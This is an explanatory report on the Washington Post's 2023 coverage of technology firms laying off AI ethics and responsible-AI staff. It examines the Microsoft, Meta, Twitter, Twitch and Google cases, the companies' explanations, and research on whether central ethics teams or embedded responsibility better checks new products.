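# The Washington Post's 2023 report on technology companies cutting AI ethics and responsible-AI teams

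## What did the Washington Post report, and what prompted it?

On 30 March 2023 the Washington Post published "As AI booms, tech firms are laying off their ethicists", by Gerrit De Vynck and Will Oremus. It reported that technology companies were laying off employees they had hired to study the harm that their artificial intelligence (AI) systems might do. The layoffs were news because the same industry was hurrying to release generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content on request. The worry was that the new products would reach the public with fewer people inside the companies looking for what could go wrong.

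Scholars have since cited the report as evidence of a general pattern. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, cite it alongside other news stories to show that technology firms created ethics offices, advertised them as proof of good conduct and then closed them. The closures apparently caused the companies little disruption, which they take as a sign that the offices had little power. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, cite the Post for repeated layoffs and turmoil in AI ethics teams, and for critics' charge of "ethics washing", or advertising a commitment to ethics without acting on it. Neither work uses the report as a source on any one company's cuts.

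These readings are hard to reconcile with the worry about new products, because if the staff had little power, their departure removed little protection.

### Ethics, responsible AI, and trust and safety

"Ethicists" is a loose word for people in several jobs. *Responsible AI* is a company's work to find and reduce the harms that its AI systems may cause, such as biased results, false output or misuse. An *ethics team* studies such harms and advises the people who build products, but usually has no power to stop a release. Ahlawat and colleagues list the daily tasks as measuring the harms of AI products, writing internal guidance, maintaining software tools that reduce harm, auditing, and "red teaming", in which staff attack their own system to find its weak points.

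Companies often attach these teams to their legal compliance departments, according to DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Cutting Down on Ethics*. Compliance staff check that a company obeys the law, but companies that advertise their ethics usually imply that they do more than the law requires. Biddle and colleagues define an AI ethics office as a part of an organisation that works with the other parts, including research and development, so that the organisation builds and uses AI in line with ethical values. They deliberately leave success out of the definition, so an office that everyone ignores still counts.

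*Trust and safety* staff write and enforce the rules against abuse on a platform. They deal mainly with what users do, whereas an ethics team deals with what the company's own system does. For example, a moderator who removes a threat from a livestream works in trust and safety, while an engineer who tests whether an image-cropping tool favours lighter faces works on responsible AI. The two kinds of work overlap in practice, because a recommendation algorithm that spreads abusive posts is a problem for both teams. Ahlawat and colleagues found that some companies put their AI ethics staff under trust and safety. Many trust and safety staff do no AI ethics work, however.

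The distinction between content monitors and AI ethics staff matters when counting layoffs. Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) describes separate cuts to the two groups at Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming site. Former employees said the company had laid off about 15% of the staff who watched for abusive or illegal behaviour and had closed a new team monitoring the ethics of its AI. A single total for "safety and ethics" would consist largely of content monitors and reveal little about who was examining the AI.

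### Why companies hired them

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, dates the start of active work on responsible AI at most technology companies to 2018. The industry's reputation had been falling for some time. *‘It’s an especially bad time’* (Duffy, 2023), a CNN report, recounts that online platforms came under scrutiny after the 2016 US presidential election for their effects on users, elections and society, and that many firms started to invest in safeguards. The Cambridge Analytica affair followed, over a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Congress summoned executives to testify about misinformation and competition. By the end of 2018, the Financial Times had picked "techlash" as the word that best summed up the year.

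*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies responded to this pressure by publishing principles, hiring social scientists to do research and compliance work, and paying engineers to build technical fixes. Critics soon called some of these efforts theatre.

Google's case shows how closely the hiring followed protest. *Politics by Automatic Means?* traces *Politics by Automatic Means?*

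 traces the company's ethics policies to anger among employees and the public over Project Maven, a US Defense Department drone programme that used Google's software. Google published its AI Principles in 2018, and in March 2019 it announced an outside council to advise on them. The council had unpaid members, was to meet four times a year and could only make recommendations. Google dissolved it after nine days because of objections to its membership. That same week O’Brien and Lerman (2019), in *Real or artificial?*, reported for the Associated Press that the biggest companies were keen to advertise their care over AI, and that sceptics saw window dressing.

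A company that hires ethicists partly to repair its reputation has less reason to keep them once its attention moves elsewhere. Their findings can also embarrass the company, as happened at Google in 2020.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's team on ethical AI. In 2020 they worked together on a paper about the risks of large language models, the systems that now underlie chatbots, which Google was building. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) lists deliberate misuse among the dangers they discussed. Gebru left in December 2020 after an internal dispute over the paper. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) links her exit to her criticism of Google's stance on diversity in its AI unit, an account Google also disputed. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

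Whatever the exact cause, the two departures made people doubt that an employee could criticise her employer's main line of research and keep her job. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) concluded that companies could let go of even prominent ethics staff when corporate interests came first. This mattered outside Google too, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), because external researchers can do little more than probe a finished system, while in-house ethicists are a much stronger check if the company lets them work. Two departures from one company are thin evidence about an industry, but they meant that AI ethicists' independence was already in question when the 2023 layoffs came.

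### Layoffs and the race after ChatGPT

The first pressure on technology companies in early 2023 was to cut costs. By Bove's figure, they had laid off more than 300,000 people since the previous year. Bloomberg Law, which counted only from late 2022, put the number above 200,000. Managers looking for savings could easily choose to cut an AI ethics team, because it advised on other people's products and had none of its own to sell.

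The second was competition. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success led other companies to rush out similar products. Microsoft, which backed OpenAI, built the technology into its Bing search engine. Google, which according to DataEthics had held back its generative products because of the ethical risks, released a chatbot called Bard. Reviewers who find a problem often have to ask for a delay, and any delay puts a company at a disadvantage when its competitors are moving quickly.

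If companies were only saving money, ethics staff should have lost their jobs at about the same rate as everyone else. A higher rate would suggest that executives had come to see them as an obstacle, or at least as a luxury. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* puts the ethics layoffs in the dozens, against tens of thousands across the large companies. But the published numbers don't include the size of the ethics teams before the layoffs, so nobody can work out the rate for ethics staff.

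### Seventeen days in March

On 13 March, the technology newsletter Platformer published *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team a week earlier. Fortune covered the news the next day in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023).

On 29 March the Financial Times surveyed cuts at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter. Bove pointed out that day that other publications had been the first to report many of the layoffs on the list; Wired, for example, had covered the end of Twitter's ethical AI team the previous November. The Financial Times brought these cases together, and similar news from five companies within months called for a common explanation, whereas one closed team could have been a local reorganisation.

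The newspaper also quoted former insiders by name. Andrew Strait, once a policy researcher at Google's sister company DeepMind, called the number of departures shocking at a time when companies arguably needed more such teams than ever. Josh Simons, a former AI ethics researcher at Facebook, said the teams were among the few internal defences that kept engineers mindful of affected communities.

In an open letter published on the same day as the survey, signatories asked AI developers to pause work for six months on systems more advanced than those already available. Developers were to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols that independent outside experts could oversee. The signatories described the laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race". They included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Harari and Elon Musk, whose layoffs at Twitter had included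 its ethical AI team.

Much of the coverage treated the letter and the layoffs as one story. But the signatories wanted to slow the development of more powerful systems across the industry, while ethics teams mostly worked on particular products at a single company. Restoring all of those teams would not have produced the pause the signatories sought. Both the letter and the layoffs raised the suspicion that competition was determining how fast companies developed AI.

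The Post published its report the day after the Financial Times survey appeared. One day is little time to report such a story from scratch, so De Vynck and Oremus had probably started before the survey came out. The broader prompt was a winter of layoffs at companies that were releasing AI products faster than before.

### What a reader can conclude from such reporting

Much of this journalism relies on anonymous sources. Platformer relied on current and former Microsoft employees, and the former Twitch workers asked Bloomberg Law to withhold their names to protect their job prospects. Academics meet the same reluctance. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and completed 25 interviews; many who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Anonymity is therefore not a sign of a weak story in this field, but it keeps readers from judging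 whether a source was in the meeting or heard about it later. People who have just lost their jobs may also have personal reasons to think badly of the decision.

Company statements have the opposite bias, and they are often compatible with the report they appear to rebut. A firm can call responsible AI a priority and still dismiss some of the people who work on it. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer critical questions about it, and that failing to answer in good faith is a reason to suspect ethics washing, though the suspicion may be wrong. This rule is useful, but a company may fail to reply for a mundane reason. Twitter, for example, had had no active press team since November 2022.

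The reporting is strongest on whether a team closed, because several employees can confirm a closure and the company can deny a false report. Platformer had the date and hour of the call on which Microsoft's staff learned the news, and Microsoft responded by praising the team's past work. Motive is harder to establish. Platformer also obtained a recording in which Microsoft executives spoke of pressure from the top to put OpenAI's technology into products quickly, which is good evidence of haste but does not prove that haste was the reason for the layoffs. One employee told Platformer that the decision had exposed people to risk, an informed prediction that only the products' later record could test.

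*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that competition weakens ethical oversight even where the formal structures remain. Frimpong worked alone from public documents and press reports, and he acknowledges that these sources don't show how the companies make decisions internally. Because the study relies partly on journalism, it can't independently confirm that reporting.

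The claim about Google deserves the most caution. According to Information Age, a source with inside knowledge of Alphabet, Google's parent company, told the Financial Times that the 12,000 people losing their jobs included staff who oversaw ethical AI. Google replied that it could not specify the proportion. A spokesperson told Fortune that the claims were "inaccurate" and that the company was still investing in its responsible-AI teams. Google's first answer did not deny the cuts, so it is reasonable to believe that some of these employees lost their jobs, but there is no basis for saying how many.

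## Which teams were cut, and how did the companies explain it?

The evidence is better for the other four companies than for Google. Their cuts began in September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ended in March 2023. Meta and Microsoft moved most of the affected employees to other jobs, while Twitter and Twitch laid theirs off.

| Company and team | Task | Size | Date | What happened | Company's reply |
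|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Responsible Innovation | Advise product teams on possible harms to society | About two dozen | September 2022 | Meta disbanded the team and reassigned most members | Still committed to the team's goals |
| Twitter: META | Audit Twitter's algorithms for bias and other harms | 17 | November 2022 | Twitter laid off all but one | None |
| Google: responsible-AI staff | Apply the company's AI Principles | Unpublished | January 2023 | At least three people lost their jobs | Claims "inaccurate"; investment continuing |
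| Microsoft: Ethics and Society | Turn AI principles into product design | About 30 in 2020, seven at the end | October 2022 and 6 March 2023 | Microsoft moved most members, then laid off the rest | Office of Responsible AI remained; total investment growing |
| Twitch (Amazon): Responsible AI | Monitor the ethics of Twitch's AI | Unpublished | March 2023 | Twitch closed the team | Nothing beyond its general layoff announcement |

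### Microsoft

The Ethics and Society team helped Microsoft's designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles, which a separate group, the Office of Responsible AI, had written. A former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the principles and have no idea how they applied, so the team showed them how and made rules where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product could do during its development. By 2022 the team was looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's technology into all its products, and had written a memo about one of the first of these products, an image generator.

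The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. In the meeting on Platformer's recording, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". He said much of the team would therefore move elsewhere in the company.

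One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's significant negative effects on society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," he replied, because the pressures remained the same. He assured the staff that the team would survive, but said it was "evolving" and would hand more of its work to the product teams. The remaining members found that they had too few people to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, about five months later, Montgomery told them that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

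That interval places the recorded meeting in about October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT came out, so Microsoft's leaders were in a hurry to release OpenAI's models even before ChatGPT's success set off a race among their competitors. They had a commercial reason to hurry. When Microsoft relaunched Bing with AI in early 2023, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market taken from Google would be worth $2 billion a year.

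Some reports, including Hein's *Microsoft Cuts AI Ethics and Society Team as Part of Layoffs* and the account in Information Age, date the cut to January. The dates differ because Microsoft announced the layoffs in January, but the last members of Ethics and Society learned in March that they had lost their jobs. On 18 January, Nadella (2023) announced in *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity* that the company would cut 10,000 jobs by the end of its third fiscal quarter and that only some of the people affected would hear that day. That quarter ended on 31 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft announces plan to lay off 10,000 employees, 5% of workforce* (2023).

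Microsoft said publicly that it had closed one team while increasing its total investment in responsible AI. It gave its fullest explanation in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), a May post by Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer. She wrote that the final closure had affected seven people and that other former members had moved to user research and design teams. She said nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. By her account, the company had concluded that a single team could not meet its objectives, and it had copied the structure it already used for privacy and security, with a senior leader in each business group and a network of trained "champions".

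Crampton also said Microsoft had improved its responsible-AI work through new spending on the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, through which the company sells access to OpenAI's models. She didn't say in her post how much of that money went to preventing harm and how much to running the service.

### What the headcounts leave out

The team's seven layoffs were 0.07% of Microsoft's 10,000. AdExchanger (2023) reported that Microsoft had cut "all 30 members" of the team, but 30 was the team's size in 2020, not the number of people laid off. Most members transferred to other parts of Microsoft, though the exact number is uncertain because the team's size just before the October reorganisation is unpublished and some people may have left voluntarily since 2020.

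Nobody can calculate the rate at which responsible-AI staff lost their jobs across the industry, but Crampton's figures allow a rough estimate for Microsoft. Adding the seven who were cut to the 129 full-time staff gives a total of 136, so Microsoft cut about 5%. Nadella put the company-wide cut at just under 5%. The comparison is crude, because the 129 may include people hired after the layoffs and Microsoft decided whom to count, but it gives no sign that Microsoft dismissed responsible-AI staff at an unusual rate.

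The total of 350 is harder to interpret because more than 220 of these people also had other duties, and Microsoft did not publish how much of their time they spent on responsible AI. An employee who moves from a central team to a product team stays in the count, even if her new manager gives her different work. The count also does not show who could delay a product. Microsoft later reported that its responsible-AI "community" had grown to more than 400 people by the end of 2023. This supports its claim of growing investment, at least in headcount, but Microsoft could still have lost a skill that only the small team had. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Meyer that Microsoft's approach was probably unstable in the long run without a central team.

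Layoff figures can also make the cuts look deeper than they were. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, wrote in Anchor Change's *One Click Deeper* that she was frustrated by news outlets drawing simple conclusions from partial data. She worried about how the layoffs would affect elections, but pointed out that people were still doing the work, even at Twitter.

### Twitter

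Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team, which was unrelated to the company Meta, audited Twitter's algorithms and, unusually, published much of what it found. Its head was Rumman Chowdhury, who had joined when Twitter bought her start-up.

The best-known audit examined the software that cropped photographs for previews. It used a "saliency" algorithm, which estimates where people will look first in an image. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* describes how researchers joined pictures of people of different races and genders at random and recorded which person the algorithm favoured. The results differed from an even split by 8% in favour of women and by 4% in favour of white people over black people. Twitter published the full research as *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), stopped using the algorithm, and let users decide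 how to crop their pictures.

The team then invited outsiders to look for problems it had missed. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) ran for a week from 30 July and was open to anyone with an account at HackerOne, a service through which companies pay people to report security flaws. Prizes totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* recounts that the winning entry showed the algorithm preferred slim, young faces with light or warm skin. The runners-up found a bias against white or grey hair and a preference for English over Arabic script. The company's published test, which compared people by race and gender, could not have detected these biases.

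In October 2021 Twitter reported that its ranking algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries it studied. The researchers could not tell why. The same Platformer article praised Twitter for publishing such work but warned that teams like META were fragile and could disappear in a round of budget cuts.

Elon Musk bought Twitter a year later. Business Insider reported that members of META expected him to close the team and hurried to publish their studies before the sale went through. The layoffs began on the evening of 3 November 2022, about a week after he took over. Gizmodo (2022) collected posts from about half a dozen members who had lost their jobs, and one wrote that the entire team "minus one" was gone. AdExchanger later reported that the team had shrunk from 17 people to one, which matches her account.

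Twitter did not answer questions about META. Its only explanation was an email to all staff about putting the company on "a healthy path". Musk was certainly trying to save money, and ordered up to $1 billion a year in infrastructure savings. But META lost 94% of its people, while the company as a whole lost roughly half of its 7,500, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk has laid off entire teams at Twitter, employees say*. Twitter also eliminated its human rights team and an accessibility engineering team, so Musk evidently considered several kinds of work dispensable.

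Chowdhury suspected a political motive. She told Wired, in remarks the Berkman Klein Center reproduced, that people wrongly believed ethics teams served a "woke liberal agenda" when their work was scientific. She was well placed to know what her team had feared, but Musk's own reasons are not on record.

### Twitch and Meta

On 20 March 2023 the chief executive of Twitch announced just over 400 layoffs, about 15% of its workforce. In *An update about our workforce*, Clancy (2023) blamed the economy and said that users and revenue had grown more slowly than the company expected. He did not mention AI. Employees did not learn who would go until that Friday. Liao's *Twitch lays off employees via Google Meet video calls* listed Responsible AI among the affected areas, along with marketing, customer support and others.

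Bloomberg Law reported that the same share of content monitors lost their jobs, about 50 people by CNBC's count, so Twitch seems to have cut this group in proportion to everyone else. But it closed the AI ethics team altogether. One former employee told Duffy that responsible AI did not bring in revenue directly, but that cutting it could hurt the business in the long run because AI was about to cause more safety and ethical problems. Twitch declined to comment beyond Clancy's announcement.

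Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team six months earlier, in September 2022. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set it up in 2018 to help product teams notice possible harms to society from their products. Its members included engineers and specialists in civil rights and ethics. They once advised against letting Facebook Dating users filter people by race, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking are we the baddies*.

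*Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reported that most of the team's two dozen members would get other roles at Meta, although the company did not guarantee jobs for all of them. In March 2023, Meta told Bove that most were still there and now worked directly with product teams. Accounts differ on whether Meta gave a reason for cutting the team. Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* (2022) found none in the company's statement, but IT World Canada reported that a spokesperson thought the resources would be better spent on teams dealing with specific issues.

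That explanation fits what Meta was doing elsewhere. It had reorganised all its AI staff that summer, and *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* groups the change with similar moves at Microsoft and Google, which had brought some AI staff closer to product teams. If Meta was moving ordinary AI researchers for the same reason, the loss of a central ethics team need not reflect hostility to ethics. But Meta was also short of money. It had just reported its first fall in revenue as a public company, and Mark Zuckerberg had told staff that teams would shrink.

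### Google

Google called the Financial Times's claims about its ethics layoffs inaccurate but did not say how many people it had laid off. Three weeks later, Bloomberg reported in *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) that the responsible-AI team had lost at least three members in January, including its head of governance and programmes.

Bloomberg's account contradicts Google's if Google meant that no one in responsible AI had lost a job. But both could be true if Google meant only that it had not reduced its commitment, since it could have hired more people than it dismissed. Google could have settled the matter by publishing the size of the team. However, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) had already reported that Google, which made that promise in 2021, would not provide any figures on headcount or funding. Alex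 Hanna, who had left the team in February 2022, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened".

PYMNTS relayed a report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had made a larger cut at Jigsaw, a unit that builds content moderation tools, shrinking it by at least a third. Jigsaw mainly dealt with abuse by users, so its losses are weak evidence about who was checking Google's own AI.

### Cost, speed or structure?

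General cost-cutting explains the timing of most of the layoffs, but it explains less well why these particular teams closed. Seven salaries made almost no difference to Microsoft, which was cutting 10,000 jobs, and Nadella had promised to keep hiring in strategic areas while calling AI the next major wave of computing. Harbath suggested to Duffy that executives might have picked such staff because companies had spent heavily on safety for years and still got nothing but criticism, so their leaders began to wonder whether it was worth the money.

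Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, told Duffy that Twitter had given other companies cover by acting first. But Twitter was not the first to cut its AI ethics team. Meta broke up its team two months before Musk's layoffs, and Microsoft had already reduced its own to seven people. Twitter's example may still have made the later layoffs easier.

The evidence that pressure to release products faster led to the cuts comes mostly from Microsoft, where an executive gave it as the reason for breaking up the team. At Google, employees told Bloomberg that leaders had declared a competitive "code red" in December 2022 and that staff responsible for the safety of new products had been told not to get in the way. No published evidence connects that instruction with the three layoffs in January. Nothing similar has been reported about Twitch, and Meta and Twitter made their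 cuts before ChatGPT was released.

Only Microsoft and Meta claimed to be changing their structure, and the transfers show that the change was real. At Microsoft, this explanation is compatible with the one about speed, because Montgomery presented the new structure as a response to pressure from above. Crampton said publicly that experience had taught Microsoft which structures worked best, and did not mention the pressure. Montgomery's account of October is more persuasive because he was speaking privately and had no reason to make the company look hasty, though a manager with bad news may also be glad to blame his superiors.

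Restructuring explains the March dismissals less well. If Microsoft wanted ethics specialists in its product teams, it could have moved the last seven there, as it had their colleagues. Instead, it dismissed them during company-wide layoffs, and cost-cutting is the most likely reason.

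## Did the cuts weaken checks on new products?

Whether the cuts weakened companies' internal checks depends partly on what ethics teams could do before the layoffs. An internal check is any step that can change, delay or stop a release because it may cause harm. The best-documented example comes from Microsoft's Ethics and Society team in 2022, while the team still existed.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

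Bing Image Creator makes pictures from written descriptions, using OpenAI's DALL-E model. Microsoft's ethics staff described the tool's risks in a memo, which Platformer later quoted. Tests had shown that a prompt naming only an artist and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Anyone could therefore get a picture in a living artist's style without paying the artist. The team thought few artists had agreed to let developers train models on their work. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made.

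The staff proposed that Microsoft either block prompts containing the names of living artists or set up a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that its responsible-AI team had done further work as a result.

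Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft could have made a smaller change while rejecting the two proposals. Platformer did not report what the change was, so its account doesn't show whether the change protected artists.

A lawsuit over another image generator shows that the team's worries about consent were reasonable. In February 2023 Getty Images sued the generator's maker, Stability AI, and accused it of improperly using more than 12 million pictures to train its system. The lawsuit is not evidence that Microsoft's tool caused harm.

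Microsoft closed the team five months after the launch, so the closure cannot explain why the two remedies failed. The team could find problems and suggest solutions, but it could not make the company accept them.

### How much power ethics staff had

Microsoft's case seems to have been fairly ordinary. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023, and several of them lost their jobs before or after the interview. The participants had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. A product team loses little when someone measures a bias, but fixing it may mean dropping a feature or missing a launch date. One applied scientist had three months to review a major product and recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release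 procedures.

Even so, ethics teams' advice sometimes changed a product. One team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product, but the product team saw the function as a selling point. After some argument, the product team kept it but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system. If Microsoft's reply about Image Creator is accurate, the memo may have led to a similar compromise. A company that closes a team with this much influence loses some protection, though less than the word "safeguard" suggests.

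Sociologists use the term *decoupling*, as Ali and colleagues explain, for a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what its staff do, or between what they do and the results. A company may publish a fairness policy but never test its products for fairness, or its staff may run the tests diligently while the product stays the same. The second kind will be harder for outsiders to detect, because the company can truthfully point to the tests. The Image Creator memo looks closer to the second kind, since the staff did the work but, by their account, the company ignored their main recommendations.

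Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, of whom 21 worked mainly on ethics and four worked on machine learning more generally. The researchers identified three barriers. The first was the launch deadline. Product managers controlled time and money, and product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious suggestion meant a delay.

The second barrier was that companies rewarded employees for raising revenue or the number of users, and neither figure shows harm that was prevented. One intern had to look for proof that harm linked to a platform would hurt the company more than the user activity it would lose by reducing that harm. He did not think he had seen any while he was there.

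Frequent reorganisation was the third. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects people had already tried. Ethics staff without formal authority relied on knowing whom to approach, and each reorganisation broke some of these relationships. This matters for Microsoft and Meta, which moved most of their ethics staff to other jobs, because a team can lose much of its influence even when nearly everyone in it stays employed.

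These weaknesses predate the race to release generative AI. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. One of the researchers was Rumman Chowdhury, who later led Twitter's META team. Eleven of the practitioners volunteered for responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, and more than half worked on it alone. Some tasks went undone because nobody knew whose job they were. The researchers then held a workshop, where several groups asked for the power to veto AI systems, with no other consideration able to override the veto. They put this request first, which suggests that companies did not already grant that power.

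By 2023, some companies had better release reviews. Ahlawat and colleagues describe reviews with several checkpoints, at which named people had to approve the product. Reviewers could demand essential changes before launch and schedule those that would take longer for later versions. At one company the review began as voluntary, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. It became compulsory once senior leaders supported it. A company that kept such a review through the layoffs still had its strongest check on new products, if the remaining staff had time to carry it out.

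### Central teams and embedded responsibility

Microsoft and Meta said they were moving the work closer to their products. That meant replacing a central team that serves many product teams with embedded responsibility, where each product team handles the harms of its own product. If embedding works better, the closures could have strengthened the checks.

There is a good case that the teams checked few new products even before the cuts. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that small teams could not possibly keep auditing everything the company made. He was surely right, since even 30 people could not have followed all of Microsoft's products. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but an ethics team is unlikely to be checking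 the work of product managers who have never heard of it.

Members of a product team also know what it is planning. Ahlawat and colleagues heard from a manager whose coworkers sometimes kept release dates secret, and from a scientist who could audit a product only by writing programs to collect its output from outside. People on the product team should not need such workarounds.

A central team can make other employees less careful. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs. Some of the managers had done nothing about responsible AI because they believed another team was dealing with it. One said he was "just trusting" that his colleagues had already approved the tool he was using. Closing the central team ought to remove this excuse, as long as everyone knows the team is gone and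 who has taken over its work.

But the same research casts doubt on whether product managers would take over. About 77% of the people surveyed said it was unclear what "responsibility" looked like in practice, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. One interviewee explained that promotions depended on shipping products, so a manager who held something back could damage her career. The managers described themselves as "guardrails", who uphold standards set by their superiors, rather than "gatekeepers", who decide whether a product goes out. Yet engineers and ethics staff in earlier studies thought product managers made that decision. When each group believes the decision belongs to someone else, a company can assign responsibility to its product teams without anyone taking it on. Smith and colleagues warn that this is likely unless the company also defines people's roles and changes what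 it rewards.

The director who thought central audits impossible said he had never noticed an ethics problem close to a launch and that such issues rarely came up because the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been sincere, but people easily overlook faults when they check their own work.

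Members of a central team have less reason to overlook problems, because their careers don't depend on any one launch. They can also specialise. In the review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that practitioners lacked the expertise or training for responsible-AI work, even when it was part of their job. Some tried to make a model fair by deleting information about sex from its data, which often fails because other details can indicate a person's sex. A specialist can stop product teams across the company from repeating this mistake. Central staff can also build a single test for bias into the software that all engineers use, as some of Ahlawat's participants had done.

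A dedicated ethics team can also protect people who never use the product. The artists in the Image Creator memo were not necessarily Microsoft's customers, and copying their style might well have made the tool more popular. Ahlawat's participants found that they could usually persuade a product team by citing a law, a flaw in the product or a public-relations crisis, but seldom by other means. One manager said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it hurt the product and the company faced no legal risk. This is probably why Microsoft's staff wrote so much about damage to the company's brand. Someone in the company needs to have the job of looking for outsiders who are harmed, and a product manager with a deadline is unlikely to do it well.

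Microsoft defended its new structure by comparing it with the one it used for privacy and security. Several of Ali's participants also admired those fields, where formal checks are routine. However, Ahlawat and colleagues cite research by legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that privacy staff at technology companies often produced extensive documents and procedures that gave users little protection. Embedding can fail in the same way if teams complete a form and then release the product as planned.

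Deng and colleagues recommend that companies build responsible AI into ordinary product reviews and launch decisions, while also employing dedicated staff, making someone clearly responsible for the outcome and giving employees a way to take disputes to senior managers. Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft, which has an interest in this conclusion because it says it has adopted a similar arrangement. However, the researchers also include evidence critical of the industry. More than 120 of the studies they reviewed reported that companies gave responsible AI less support than other AI development.

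Their recommendation fits the rest of the evidence better than either pure model. By that standard, Microsoft's cut was a partial loss, because the company kept the Office of Responsible AI but dismissed the last of the specialists who had turned the office's principles into designs. Twitter and Twitch did not claim to have moved the work into their product teams, so their cuts can't be defended as embedding. Both companies probably lost much of their ability to find problems, although there is little sign that their ethics teams could ever stop a release.

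### Why the effect is hard to measure

One finding seems to point the other way, because responsible-AI work became more professional in the same years that several well-known companies were closing teams. According to Deng and colleagues, companies mostly improvised this work before 2022, while studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests and standard documentation. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that people had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

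The closures may still have done harm. The improvement may have happened at other companies, or it might have been larger without the cuts. Researchers who recruit participants from responsible-AI jobs also tend to miss companies that have abolished those jobs. Most studies in the review dealt with older systems that classify or predict, so their findings may not apply to the generative products that companies were hurrying to release in 2023.

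The interview studies have a different limitation. Ali, Ahlawat and their colleagues concealed the companies' names to protect the people they interviewed, so readers can't connect an answer with the closure of a particular team. They also relied on what employees remembered and believed, and did not inspect the products. Interviews are a good way to discover how a check fails, but they can't show how many harmful features a team would have caught if it had not been closed. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

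Smith and colleagues found that respondents whose company had a policy on generative AI had 14.44 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing, or red teaming. For leadership commitment, the odds ratios ran from 1.94 to 4.42, depending on the practice. The narrower result about generative AI policies is the source of the figure in their broader claim that leadership commitment and organisational principles make some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely.

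Odds also differ from likelihood, because they are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For example, if 5% of people at companies without a policy did adversarial testing, multiplying their odds by 14.44 would raise the share to about 43%, less than nine times the original 5%.

Even the corrected figure shows only an association. A company that worries about harm may both write a policy and pay for testing, so the policy may not be the cause. Respondents reported their own behaviour, and many worked in industries such as manufacturing and retail. Google funded the research, and a large technology company in California helped to recruit the interviewees, though it did not see their answers. Above all, the survey compared companies with different policies at one time and did not follow any company through the loss of an ethics team.

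A study of whether a cut weakened checks would compare products the ethics team had served with products at the same company it had not served, before and after the cut. For example, the share of known problems that product teams fixed before launch might fall from 60% to 40% for products the ethics team had served, and from 60% to 50% for the rest. General pressure to release faster could explain a ten-point fall in both groups. The further ten-point fall for products the team had served would be an estimate of the cut's effect.

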